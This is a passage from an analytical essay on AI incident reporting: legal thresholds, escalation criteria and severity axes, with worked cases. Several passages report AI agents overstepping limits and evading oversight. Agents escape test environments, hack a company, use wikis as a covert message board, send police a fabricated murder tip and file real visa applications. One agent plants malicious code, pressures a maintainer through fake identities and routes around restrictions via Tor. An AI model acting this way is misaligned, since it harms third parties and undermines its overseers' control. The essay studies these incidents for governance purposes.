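4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to elicit it does not count.

Only the clause on deception clearly applies before anyone is harmed. Gomez and colleagues object to this because a developer can see that someone has stolen its weights but usually cannot see what the thief does with them. By the time anyone can link a death to the theft, it may be too late to contain the weights.

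Gomez and colleagues are right on their main point, but in places they rely on the wrong definition of a critical safety incident. They cite the Labor Code's whistleblower section, which counts a theft of model weights if it leads to death, bodily injury *or property damage*. The definition that governs reports to the state is in the Business and Professions Code and leaves out property damage, and the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill has the same wording. The broader definition only helps determine which employees the whistleblower section covers. If criminals used stolen weights for a $200 million fraud that injured nobody, the theft clause would not require the company to report it. The gap they identify is therefore wider than their account of the theft clause suggests.

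An earlier, broader version of New York's RAISE Act also covered warning signs that a model could cause critical harm, such as unauthorised access to its weights, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. The final version, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, is closer to California's law and adopts some of its key definitions, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer it, and the law firm Alston & Bird expects the department to issue rules on incident reporting. Matias and Zhang still found in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (October 2026) that no standards existed for AI incidents.

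These triggers all differ somewhat from SSVC because they lead first to a report rather than a response. California's Office of Emergency Services must review the reports it receives, and it or the Attorney General may pass them to other parts of government, but the law doesn't tie any type of incident to a particular emergency measure. Mengesha, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, argues that institutions should tell one another in advance how they would act on a signal. Otherwise, even officials who received a correct report on time would have to decide what to do with it.

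### Eight criteria and ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues wrote their own set of questions for one decision: whether an AI incident needs an international response. There are three possible results. "Escalate" means mobilising other countries, "alert" means sharing information or offering support, and "discard" means that no international response is needed. An assessor works through eight criteria in order:

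1. **Cause:** If AI was not a causal factor, discard the incident. If the evidence is weak, keep it for now and investigate further.
2. **Scope:** Check whether the rules exclude the field in which the system was used.
3. **Immediate triggers:** Escalate if a model gave expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, if someone has taken the weights of a dangerous model and nobody has confirmed containment, or if the developer may be unable to stop a system.
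4. **Pattern:** If a related incident with the same root cause happened in the past 30 to 90 days, depending on the type of cause, assess them together.
5. **Severity:** Escalate if harm in any one category reaches level 4 (Severe) or 5 (Catastrophic) on MIT's scale.
6. **Spread:** Escalate if harm has occurred in at least two jurisdictions, or if harm is still spreading across borders and another country must help contain it. Harm that is spreading across borders and is irreversible also qualifies.
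7. **Irreversibility:** Escalate if permanent harm in one country has consequences for others. Assessors judge this in four layers, from stopping the process to restoring society.
8. **Near misses:** Issue an alert if an averted incident would have reached level 4 and the same failure could affect other developers or countries. Otherwise, discard it.

The team then applied these questions to ten documented events and to variations on them. Five of the ten events led to escalation, two to alerts and three to discards.

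| Incident | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| State-linked hackers used Anthropic's Claude Code to spy on critical infrastructure in several countries | Escalate | Severity level 4 |
| Users of xAI's Grok made sexualised images of real people without their consent | Escalate | Spread across borders |
| Researchers found an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents | Alert | Near miss |
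| Chatbot users suffered psychological harm | Escalate | Spread across borders; severity unclear |
| An AI agent published an attack on a programmer who had rejected its code | Alert | Could happen at larger scale |
| Indian authorities stopped an alleged plot to use the poison ricin | Discard | No confirmed AI involvement |
| Israel's military reportedly used AI to select targets in Gaza | Discard | Military use |
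| OpenAI allegedly did not warn police about a user who later carried out a school shooting in Canada | Discard | AI not considered a cause |
| Russian military intelligence funded an influence campaign that used AI-generated news | Escalate | Combined severity level 4 to 5 |
| A Russian-linked network published false articles for AI models to absorb in training | Escalate | Severity level 4 to 5 |

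The near-miss question was the most useful one for Moltbook, because a rule based only on realised harm would have discarded the case. Researchers got into the database in under three minutes and found about 1.5 million access tokens, some for agents with permission to handle money. The company secured the database within hours, so the realised harm was only level 2 or 3. Gomez and colleagues judged that a malicious intruder could have raised the harm to level 4 or 5.

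The ricin case shows that a single fact can decide whether a case is escalated. The accused was a doctor who already knew some toxicology, and no public evidence showed that AI had helped. If investigators had confirmed that a model gave expert help with the poison, the case would have met the third criterion and been escalated immediately, before anyone was hurt.

Gomez and colleagues discard the Gaza case because it was military. This contradicts their own rule that the framework excludes no fields, which is meant to keep severe incidents visible. They estimate that the case would otherwise have been level 5, the highest severity in the test. Under the criteria as written, it should have escalated, which would make the totals six, two and two.

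They also write that the espionage campaign triggered a "red line" under SB 53, but that claim is hard to reconcile with the statute. They mention no deaths, injuries or billion-dollar losses. The law's clause on cyberattacks concerns conduct without meaningful human oversight, and human operators stepped in at key points in the campaign. Under their own framework, the campaign met none of the immediate triggers and was escalated because of its severity.

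Ten incidents are too few to estimate how often the criteria fail, and the team picked them partly to test difficult cases. The people who wrote the rules also applied them, and no independent panel judged what the correct results were. The test is better suited to finding gaps in the rules, such as the large one it revealed.

### How the deepfake incident escalated

In January 2026, thousands of people on the social network X asked Grok to make sexualised images of real people. At the peak, it generated about 6,700 an hour. The research group AI Forensics found that nearly 10% of the content it recovered depicted minors in sexual activities. Authorities in twelve jurisdictions opened investigations.

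Gomez and colleagues give conflicting accounts of how they assessed this incident. In one passage they write that it met the severity criterion once they had combined the individual images, and in another they put the combined severity at 4 to 5. Elsewhere they write that it was level 3 in several categories and level 4 in none, and that it was escalated because it had spread across borders. This last account matches their detailed results, where the combined severity is 3 and the incident is escalated at the sixth criterion because harm had occurred in at least twelve jurisdictions. That criterion requires confirmed harm in only two jurisdictions and does not require level 4.

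The record for psychological harm is less clear. OpenAI had estimated that roughly 500,000 people a week showed possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking while using ChatGPT, and there were reports of hospitalizations and deaths. Gomez and colleagues write in their discussion that no category reached level 4, but their results table lists a combined severity of 4. A 4 should have ended the assessment at the fifth criterion, yet in the table they continue to the sixth and escalate the incident there. The cross-border evidence was also weaker than for the deepfakes, because OpenAI's figure was a worldwide total and most of the documented deaths and hospitalizations came from American reports.

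The severity criterion failed for the deepfakes, at least, and a later question made up for it. The fourth criterion had combined the separate images into one incident, but only within each category of harm, and the framework could not add a level 3 for malicious content to a level 3 for violated rights and another for lost privacy. If all the victims had lived in one country and the harm had stayed there, the incident would have been discarded with the same ratings. That might be the right answer to a question about international help, but a national regulator that copied only the severity criterion would have overlooked a serious incident.

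This is good evidence that rating incidents on separate axes can miss a serious one when no rule combines several moderate ratings. A version of DORA's counting rule would have flagged the incident, for instance by treating three level 3 ratings as one level 4. But such a rule can count the same harm more than once. A single fake image may be malicious content, a rights violation and a breach of privacy, so three level 3 ratings may not describe three separate harms.

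Missing axes may also explain the failure. Gomez and colleagues used ten categories from MIT, none of which was designed for psychological distress or loss of dignity. The scale also treated images of children the same as images of adults. MIT has since added categories for psychological harm and child sexual abuse. With those, the Grok incident might have reached level 4 on a single axis, in which case the severity criterion would have worked without any addition.

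### Incidents just below the line

Critics of thresholds point to serious warnings that fall just short of the threshold. On 5 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that a swarm of its agents had written to several public websites, including a dormant German-language wiki, and used them as a message board. Hennis finds that the incident meets none of the AI Act's four outcomes. Nobody died, no infrastructure failed, and a few posts on a dormant wiki are hard to describe as serious harm to property. Yet OpenAI said afterwards that its disclosure practices needed to expand.

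In the more serious escape in July 2026, OpenAI's agents left a test environment and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. California might not have required a report of this incident either. The clauses on stolen weights and loss of control require death or injury, and none was reported. The clause on deception could apply only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls and this had shown a materially increased catastrophic risk.

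Some incidents also fall outside these laws because of who built the model. California's law covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Matias and Zhang argue that thresholds based on computing power miss the risks from agents, and they propose criteria such as autonomy, tool use and the setting in which people use a system. They cite researchers at the University of Toronto who showed in June 2026 that freely available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. Such a worm could do a lot of damage without any frontier developer having an incident to report.

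Supporters of thresholds can reply that any scheme that leads to action has to draw a line somewhere. The CVSS cut-off of 4.0 for merchants who process card payments is one such line, and stating it to one decimal place does not make it less arbitrary. A regulator can add a lighter duty for incidents below the main threshold. Gomez and colleagues do this with their alerts, and a national scheme could similarly require a short notice about an episode like the wiki one and a full report only for something worse.

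Ongoing harms need a different kind of threshold. If a chatbot badly affects a small share of its users every week, a fixed threshold is either always crossed or never crossed. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, recommend agreeing on a baseline and on the increase that should trigger escalation. Banks treat fraud this way. They expect some losses every month and escalate when losses exceed a set tolerance. But developers would first have to measure the same thing. OpenAI has published the share of weekly users with possible signs of a mental health crisis, and Anthropic has published the share of conversations in which Claude might distort a person's beliefs, values or actions. These two figures can't be compared.

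The other common complaint is that thresholds produce poor statistics. California's reporting form has four items: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of a model. New York's has the same four, according to IRMI, a publisher of insurance and risk guidance. From 2027, California's annual reports could include counts of critical safety incidents, perhaps sorted by clause. They would not show whether the typical incident was getting worse, because nobody has to rate the harm, its breadth or its reversibility. Differences between laws also make the counts harder to compare across borders, since a breach of fundamental rights can be a serious incident in Europe without being a critical safety incident in California.

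This problem is easier to fix, because people who decide by answering questions can record their answers. CISA publishes its answers on exploitation, automation and technical impact for many new software flaws, and leaves each organisation to judge what is at stake for itself. Researchers can count those answers without knowing what anyone decided. The answers amount to a short severity profile, limited to the facts that mattered for the decision.

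Stopping as soon as the answer is clear would make such data incomplete, though. In Gomez and colleagues' framework, an incident that reaches level 4 escalates before anyone has to ask about spread or irreversibility, so statistics on irreversible harm would omit many of the worst cases. Assessors could avoid this by answering the remaining questions once the emergency is over.

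## Which dimensions an AI incident report should separate

Each axis added to a severity profile makes the form slower to fill in and leaves fewer pairs of incidents that dominance can rank. A dimension deserves its own axis if it meets three conditions. It must vary independently, so that the ratings on the other axes don't determine its rating. It must change a decision that somebody has to make. And the person filling in the form must be able to know the answer, at least roughly, when the report is due.

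The axes can be correlated and still be independent enough to rate separately. Faults that reach more people may also tend to be harder to undo, but both ratings are worth having as long as some incidents are high on one and low on the other.

In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) used a similar test to choose their criteria for an international response. They began with 27 candidate dimensions, kept nine, merged nine into others and dropped nine. They considered whether each dimension was relevant to the decision, whether established frameworks had used it, and whether assessors could judge it with the information they would realistically have. An attacker's intent failed the test because assessors can rarely determine it early on, and because an international response may be necessary whatever the intent was.

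Precedent is the weakest of these conditions. Gomez and colleagues dropped a dimension for the setting in which a system was running because no comparable field uses one in a first assessment. But the difference between a test environment and a hospital ward may matter more for AI than it does in those fields.

Their choices also show that the right axes depend on who is deciding. They treat the number of people affected as part of severity because that number alone does not determine whether other countries should help. A company that has to notify those people needs the number reported separately.

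Reversibility, breadth, containment and detectability each pass the test for at least one common decision. The table gives a possible five-level scale for each, where 5 is the worst.

| Level | Reversibility | Breadth | Containment | Detectability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Full recovery within days at little cost | Fewer than 100 people | Cause and effects stopped, with confirmation | Someone would notice within minutes |
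| 2 | Full recovery within weeks at moderate cost | 100 to 999 | Cause stopped, with only known and limited effects remaining | Routine checks would find it within days |
| 3 | Full recovery only after months or at high cost | 1,000 to 9,999 | Apparently stopped, but without confirmation | Complaints or audits would reveal it within weeks |
| 4 | Partial recovery at best | 10,000 to 99,999 | Still spreading, but responders know how to stop it | Months would pass, or only a special search would find it |
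| 5 | Main loss permanent | 100,000 or more | Still spreading, with no known way to stop it | Probably nobody would ever notice |

### Reversibility

Reversibility is whether people can return things to how they were before the incident, at what cost and how soon. At level 1, a shopping assistant orders the wrong item and the customer cancels before it ships. At level 5, a model that prioritises emergency calls ranks a heart attack as minor, and the caller dies before an ambulance arrives.

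A reversibility rating helps a regulator choose a remedy. If recovery is possible, the regulator can order the company to pay for it and set a deadline. If the loss is permanent, the remaining options are to compensate the victims and prevent a repeat, for example by requiring a person to approve that type of action. The Action-Graded Severity Scale treats reversibility as a yes-or-no question, which works for a calendar invitation but not for a recovery that takes eight months.

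Gomez and colleagues assess irreversibility in four successive layers. Suppose a benefits agency's AI agent wrongly cancels payments to 5,000 families. The layers could apply as follows:

1. **Containment:** The agency stops the agent from cancelling more payments.
2. **Control restoration:** Staff regain the ability to direct and override the agent.
3. **Technical state restoration:** Staff recover the correct records from a backup and send the missing money.
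4. **Societal state restoration:** Families who lost their homes find new ones, and people trust the agency enough to apply again.

The agency might finish the technical work in two days, while some of the families remain homeless for a year. A single reversibility rating should therefore reflect the layer that recovers least, and the rater should note which layer that is. Otherwise an agency with good backups could report a 1 while families are still homeless.

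The containment layer of reversibility overlaps with a separate containment axis. If raters count containment under both, a fault that is still spreading will rate worse on both axes for the same reason. A form that has a containment axis should therefore start its reversibility rating at control restoration.

Incidents are hardest to rate when the technical damage disappears but the social damage stays. Suppose a pupil uses an image generator to make a sexualised picture of a classmate, and the platform deletes every copy within a day. Other pupils have still seen it, and after two weeks nobody can know how long the classmate will suffer. A rater could reasonably enter a 4 and mark it as uncertain. The rating should cover only the main harm, because if every lingering effect counted, almost every incident would be a 5. Even a customer who gets a refund, for example, never recovers the time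 spent on the phone.

### Breadth

Breadth is how many people, systems or jurisdictions an incident reached. These counts cannot be converted into one another, since one server may hold the records of a million people and ten victims may live in ten countries. The levels in the table are based on the number of people affected, or the number of organisations if the incident affected no identifiable individuals. A form can record the numbers of systems and countries alongside the rating.

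At level 1, a legal research tool invents a court case and one lawyer cites it. At level 5, a tax app gives four million users the wrong deadline. Each boundary between levels is ten times the previous one, so raters need only the right order of magnitude for the number of people affected, which a company can often get from its logs within hours.

The breadth rating affects how a company notifies people. It can telephone 40 customers, but it needs a public announcement to reach 400,000. The list of countries determines which authorities it has to contact. Breadth is independent of reversibility, because the tax error was broad and easy to correct, while the lost eye was neither.

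Raters also have to distinguish the people an incident exposed to harm from those it harmed. The exposed database at Moltbook, the platform for AI agents, held about 35,000 email addresses, according to Gomez and colleagues. The incident is level 4 if raters count everyone exposed, but it could be level 1 if they count only known harm. The rating for realised harm should count only the people harmed, and a separate rating for potential harm can count the rest.

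Influence campaigns make even a rough count difficult. Gomez and colleagues describe the Russian-linked Pravda network, which used more than 280 websites to feed disinformation to AI models. NewsGuard, which rates news sources, found that ten major chatbots repeated the network's claims 33% of the time. A rater could count the websites, the chatbots or the chatbots' users. The users matter most, but nobody knows how many asked about a relevant subject or how many believed the answer. The most accurate entry is probably a 5 for exposure and "unknown" for harm.

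### Containment

Containment is how fully people have stopped an incident's cause and kept its effects from spreading. At level 1, an engineer shuts down a customer service bot that has been sending abusive messages and confirms from the logs that it has sent no more. At level 5, an AI-powered worm is copying itself between machines that nobody can identify.

Responders need the containment rating first because they use it to decide whether to shut a system down, disconnect it or call for outside help. This rating is also independent of whether the harm can be reversed. An agent that keeps overcharging customers may be hard to stop even though its owner can refund every payment. A fault that caused a patient to lose an eye may already be under control, but the injury is permanent.

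Containment should improve during the response, so a rating is hard to interpret without knowing when it was made. A form should record containment at discovery and again when the case closes. Apollo Research's persistence axis is similar, but it concerns how hard a harm is to stop rather than whether anyone has stopped it.

Copied information is the hardest to contain. If someone steals a model's weights, the developer can close the security hole within an hour, but that does nothing to contain the stolen copy. Each further copy works as well as the original, and deleting one doesn't show whether others remain. Once weights are circulating publicly, the rating should be 5. If police arrest the thief and seize the computers, it might fall only to 3, because investigators can rarely prove that no other copy exists.

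Gomez and colleagues say that raising the alarm before anyone has confirmed harm is justified when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the source of the risk and the resulting harm. The theft of a dangerous model's weights could easily meet all three conditions, so a low rating for realised harm should never delay a response to an uncontained theft.

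How a data leak should be rated depends largely on whether the owner can make the copies useless. The access tokens in the Moltbook database work like passwords, and a company can cancel them so that stolen copies no longer open anything, but it can't cancel a medical history. Nobody can recall the leaked history or undo the loss of privacy, so containment and reversibility are not independent for this kind of leak. Adding a 5 on each axis would then count the same problem twice.

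### Detectability

Detectability is how likely an incident is to be noticed, how soon, and by whom. A report can record it for the incident that has just happened or forecast it for the next one of the same kind.

Gomez and colleagues excluded the time taken to detect an incident because they considered it a property of the monitoring, not of the incident. They are right that it does not belong in a measure of how bad the past incident was. If a fault did more damage because nobody noticed it for a month, the ratings for breadth and harm already include the extra damage. But a regulator deciding whether to require alarms or audits also needs the forecast, as does a company deciding whether to search its old logs for similar cases.

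A form can meet both needs by recording how the past incident was detected and rating how well a similar one would be detected in future. It should record when the incident began, when someone noticed, who noticed and when the affected people found out. The rating should assume that monitoring stays as it was, so that a company cannot improve its score by promising better alarms. Engineers who analyse possible equipment failures also score detection by looking ahead to future failures.

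An incident report should record dates separately from harm, as a false police tip shows. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5, a model Anthropic was testing, submitted an invented tip about an unsolved murder on 18 July 2026. Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026) says that Anthropic detected the tip in late September and told the police in early October. The tip did little damage because the police system had flagged it as spam and nobody investigated it. The police still called the delay "unacceptable", and a rating of harm would not reflect that complaint.

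A driverless taxi that stops in the middle of a junction, where everyone can see it, is at level 1. A hiring tool that marks down applicants who have taken time off for illness is at level 5. The hiring tool is the hardest case because each applicant sees only one rejection, and the pattern appears only when someone compares thousands of them.

Who notices an incident affects whether anyone else finds out. Gomez and colleagues write that for most types of AI incident, the early signs are visible almost entirely to developers, who have the least institutional incentive to report them. But intelligence analysts, journalists and media auditors uncovered the Russian influence campaigns, and even complete access to every developer's data would not have revealed the pattern.

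A class of incident that often goes undetected also biases the rest of a register's statistics. Suppose AI outages and biased rejections by hiring tools each happen 1,000 times a year, and people report 90% of the outages but only 5% of the rejections. The register will contain 900 outages and 50 rejections, so outages will appear to make up about 95% of these incidents when they make up half. If biased rejections are usually harder to put right, the register will also make AI incidents look more reversible than they are.

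Trends can be just as misleading. Suppose there are about 1,000 biased rejections and 5% are reported, giving 50 reports. If new audits raised the reporting rate to 40% while the true number fell by half, the number of reports would rise to 200. A statistician who knew the reporting rates could correct for them. Detectability ratings are too crude for that calculation, but they at least show which counts are likely to be far too low.

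No correction works for a class of incidents that nobody reports, so someone has to search for them. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* describes one such search, in which Anthropic found four cases of its models reaching the open internet during tests that were supposed to be offline. A register that relied on Anthropic's reports would have shown a jump when the company published the results, although the incidents were older.

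Detectability barely meets the requirement that raters know the answer in time. In October 2026, the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a federal task force, said that companies must "immediately disclose" incidents (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). A company filing on the first day can usually describe containment and give a rough figure for breadth. It may have to wait to rate reversibility until doctors or engineers have examined the damage, and detectability until investigators know how the incident went unnoticed. The form can allow for this by including an "unknown" option and a date for an update.

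### Why the four axes need a measure of harm

Suppose a drawing app's assistant permanently deletes one user's unsaved doodle. The user notices immediately and turns the assistant off. Now suppose an AI system that controls a hospital drug pump gives one patient a fatal dose, and a nurse notices immediately and disconnects it. Both incidents score 5 for reversibility and 1 for breadth, containment and detectability.

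The four axes describe how a harm lasts, spreads, stops and is discovered, but not how much it matters to the person who suffers it, so they cannot distinguish a lost doodle from a death. A profile therefore needs a fifth axis for **harm per person**, running from annoyance or a trivial loss at level 1 to death at level 5.

This axis passes the test easily because it varies independently of the other four, it affects which incidents regulators investigate and how much compensation victims receive, and people can often estimate it early. The main exception is psychological harm, which may take months to appear.

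It is also the most disputable of the five dimensions, because raters must rate different kinds of harm on the same levels. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that severity levels treat harms such as death, distress and loss of dignity as comparable, and that such scales suit deaths and property damage better than diffuse harms. A register can limit the problem by comparing levels only within one kind of harm, as MIT's tracker does.

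### Potential harm in a near miss

Potential harm matters just as much for an incident that nearly became a disaster. It makes more sense to rate the same axes twice, once for what happened and once for what could have happened, than to add potential harm as a sixth axis. A near miss can have potential breadth, irreversibility and harm per person, and one extra rating would have to compress all of these into a single number.

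The second profile needs a rule about what to imagine. Otherwise one rater will imagine a slightly worse outcome and another a catastrophe. According to Hoefer, American federal guidance defines a control near miss as an event that created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of an incident. A rater could apply a similar limit by naming the one safeguard or piece of luck that prevented the harm, then rating the most likely result without it. For the eye scan that a nurse checked in time, the rater would assume the check hadn't happened and rate the loss of an eye.

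### Departure from instructions and vulnerable victims

How far a system departed from its instructions is independent of how much harm it did. In the tests that The Next Web describes, Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs while apparently doing what its testers had asked. A model could also ignore a direct order without harming anyone.

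Whether the model departed from its instructions also affects how to respond. If it followed them, the operator needs to correct the instructions or the test environment. If it ignored them, the developer may need to change how it trains the model. Companies already use this kind of distinction when they compare incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes a group of recent cases as "significantly less severe from an alignment and security perspective" than incidents the company had disclosed earlier. That comparison is partly about what the models' conduct revealed, which is separate from what happened to the people affected.

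A rating of how far a model departed from its instructions depends on how carefully someone wrote them. Before the false murder tip, Anthropic had barred the model from logging in or opening accounts, spending money, giving out personal details and sending anything that could do damage. But Bot Mutiny reports that no instruction prohibited it from submitting a form. On a literal reading, the model may have broken no rule by inventing evidence about a murder. A company with vague instructions would report fewer departures than one with strict instructions, even if their models behaved identically. It is therefore better to describe departure as a cause, next to the severity ratings, and attach the relevant instructions.

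Gomez and colleagues argue for adjusting severity when the victims are vulnerable. A chatbot that encourages a delusion is more dangerous to a user with psychosis than to someone who is merely curious. The law also treats sexualised images of children differently from those of adults. Developers already estimate users' ages and look for signs of mental health risk, but severity scales don't use that information.

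If raters score the harm each person suffered, the score should already reflect the greater harm to a vulnerable person. Adding a point for vulnerability would count that harm twice. Information about vulnerability is more useful before the full harm is known, because it helps a rater predict how bad the harm will become. A form could record whether the victims included children, patients or others at particular risk, without scoring vulnerability separately.

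### Why confidence belongs beside severity

One argument for including confidence in the severity score is that investigators have limited time. A well-documented injury may deserve attention before a rumour of something worse, and a score that falls when the evidence is weak would rank them in that order automatically. Singh's rule for AI security incidents works this way.

If one score combines the severity of harm with the strength of the evidence, a middling score could describe a moderate incident with excellent evidence or a possible catastrophe with almost none. The moderate incident needs a remedy, while the possible catastrophe needs an urgent investigation. If the evidence for the catastrophe improves, its score will rise even though the harm has not changed, and anyone studying trends will think the incident is getting worse. With separate ratings, an investigator can still give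 priority to the well-documented case.

An incident report should therefore include a confidence level beside severity, and preferably beside each axis. A company may know exactly how many people its chatbot misled but not whether they have recovered. It could enter "5, confirmed" for breadth and "2 to 4" for reversibility. Doubt about whether AI caused the incident needs its own entry. Gomez and colleagues similarly attach a confidence level to their question about causation instead of making confidence a separate criterion.

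### Twenty visa applications

During testing in 2026, an Anthropic model submitted 20 incomplete applications for non-immigrant visas through the US State Department's public website. Curi and colleagues quote a department official who said the model submitted one in May and 19 in August. Hoefer explains that the model was supposed to complete a practice copy of the form, but the copy failed to load and the model found the real one.

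The harm was very small. The official said the department had processed none of the applications and the model had not compromised any of the department's systems. Anthropic wrote that this and similar cases had "minimal real-world impact". Harm per person and breadth are both 1. Reversibility is probably also 1, since officials can discard 20 unprocessed forms, although the account does not establish whether they have. The account also leaves unclear whether the forms contained real people's details, which could raise the harm rating.

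Anthropic discovered the applications in late September, at least three and a half months after the first one. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that reviews of test transcripts revealed the wider pattern. The company told the State Department on 8 October. Detectability is 4 because finding the problem took months and a review of past tests.

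The filings had apparently stopped by the time Anthropic found them, but that alone would justify only a 3 for containment, because nobody had yet removed the conditions that allowed them. Anthropic then cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). The task force said Anthropic had told it that no similar activity was under way, which supports a final rating of 1.

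### The UK AI Security Institute's test

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced AI models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity test between 25 and 28 July 2026. In 10 of 122 runs, AI agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet, 19 in total. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure a maintainer into approving it. A maintainer recognised the code as malicious and refused it.

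AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, so the rating for harm per person appears to be 1. AISI is slightly more cautious in its technical report, where it says that no harm resulted "to the best of our knowledge" (quoted by the software developer Willison, 2026). The report also describes an outsider who was suspicious of the code and ran it in an isolated environment, and the agent briefly gained access to that environment. The precautions kept the damage small, but the episode makes the rating less certain.

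The agents dealt with the project's maintainers, the outsider who tested the code, and other users of GitHub, which hosted the project. AISI's main account doesn't give the total number of people affected. Breadth is probably 1, because the incidents in that account involve only a few people, but it could be higher.

AISI worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind and to notify the users they had contacted. AISI published its account by 5 August, so most of the repair took little more than a week. The agents had also sent messages and files directly to people, and nobody can be sure of recalling those. A 2 for reversibility seems fair, though some copies may remain.

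AISI discovered the activity on 28 July, up to three days after it began, when its general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour. The containment score was therefore 4 at discovery and fell to 2 once the runs had stopped and AISI and GitHub had removed the known traces.

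Detection after three days would normally mean a detectability rating of 2. But the alarm went off because the agent happened to use Tor to get around some of GitHub's restrictions, and AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. Another agent that did the same things without Tor might have gone unnoticed for longer, so the rating could be 3 or even 4.

In the table below, a question mark shows that the published accounts leave a rating uncertain.

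| Axis | Visa applications | AISI test |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per person | 1? | 1? |
| Breadth | 1 | 1? |
| Reversibility | 1? | 2? |
| Containment at discovery | 3? | 4 |
| Containment after the response | 1 | 2? |
| Detectability | 4 | 2? |

The two incidents are almost the same in realised harm. Yet in an October follow-up, AISI (2026) called its own case "a serious incident" while acknowledging that it had caused no real-world harm. The incidents differ mainly in what could have happened. If officials had processed the visa applications, they would probably have wasted some time. If the maintainer had accepted the malicious code, it could have run on the computers of people who installed the software. AISI wrote that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. A second profile for potential harm would therefore give the AISI test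 a much higher rating for harm per person, and perhaps for breadth. An outsider could not rate breadth without knowing how many people use the project.

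## What is lost when several axes become one number

Suppose a register published one number per incident, the worst rating left after the response. The visa applications would get a 4 and the AISI test a 2, only because the applications took months to find. If the register used containment at discovery instead, both would get a 4, the visa applications for slow detection and the AISI test because its agents were still active. A reader who saw only the numbers would not know that the reasons differed.

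### How many profiles share a number

For example, a form might rate incidents from 0 to 4, with 4 the worst, on each of four axes: irreversibility, breadth, failed containment and difficulty of detection. There are 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625 possible profiles. Adding the four ratings loses many of the differences between them, because the total can take only 17 values, from 0 to 16, and 85 different profiles have a total of 8. Averaging loses just as much, because the average is the total divided by four.

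The maximum rule leaves only five values, and it fills them very unevenly.

| Worst rating | Number of profiles |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 15 |
| 2 | 65 |
| 3 | 175 |
| 4 | 369 |

If an incident's overall rating is its highest score on any axis, more than half of the 625 possible profiles end up at the top level. An incident rated (4, 0, 0, 0) gets the same number as one rated (4, 4, 4, 4). The rule also ignores harms that add up, as with the Grok deepfakes, which were level 3 in several categories. Real incidents won't be spread evenly over the profiles, so the rule may hide less in practice than these counts suggest.

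The next table has four invented incidents:

- **A:** A travel app shows two million customers the wrong baggage allowance.
- **B:** A transcription tool leaves an allergy out of one patient's notes, and the patient suffers permanent damage.
- **C:** An agent keeps renting new servers faster than its owner can find and close them.
- **D:** A payroll tool underpays several hundred people, and the company takes weeks to put it right.

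| | Irreversibility | Breadth | Failed containment | Difficulty of detection | Average | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| D | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

All four incidents have the same average. The maximum rule separates D from the others but gives A, B and C the same result. Any formula that treats the axes alike will also give A, B and C the same result, because they contain the same four ratings in a different order. There are only 70 ways to choose four ratings when the order doesn't matter, so such a formula can produce at most 70 different results.

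A rule that treats the axes differently can keep more information. The register could even write the four ratings as the digits of a single number, so that A becomes 1412 and B becomes 4112, without losing anything. But that number would be a bad measure of severity, because sorting incidents by it puts irreversibility ahead of everything else, so 4000 ranks above 3444.

### What the missing detail costs

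Whether the lost information matters depends on what people do with the number. Suppose incidents A, B and C are equally likely. A needs a public correction, B needs medical care and compensation, and C needs help from the companies that rent out the servers. The total damage is 1 with the right response and 10 with a wrong one, because the harm continues until the response is corrected.

An official who can read the profile always picks the right response, which carries a loss of 1. An official who sees only the average, or only the maximum, has to guess and is right one time in three. A wrong response carries a loss of 10, so the expected loss from guessing is (1 + 10 + 10) / 3 = 7. Reading the profile therefore reduces the expected loss by 6 per incident.

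That saving would shrink under other assumptions. If 80% of such incidents were like A, always issuing a public correction would cost 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.8 on average, and the profile would save only 1.8. If an official could carry out all three responses every time, at a cost of 3, the profile would save 2. The profile saves the most when incidents with the same number need different responses, carrying out every response is impractical, and mistakes are costly.

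For some decisions, one number is as useful as the full profile. Suppose a company only has to decide whether to notify a regulator, and the law requires notice whenever any axis is at 4. The company must report A, B and C but not D. The maximum gives the right answer for all 625 profiles. Although 369 of them share the top level, the law treats them alike. The average doesn't work because it is 2 for all four incidents, so it can't distinguish D from the others. A summary is good enough for a decision if any two profiles with the same summary call for the same action, so judging an aggregation rule requires knowing which decisions people will base on it.

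### Blackwell's theorem

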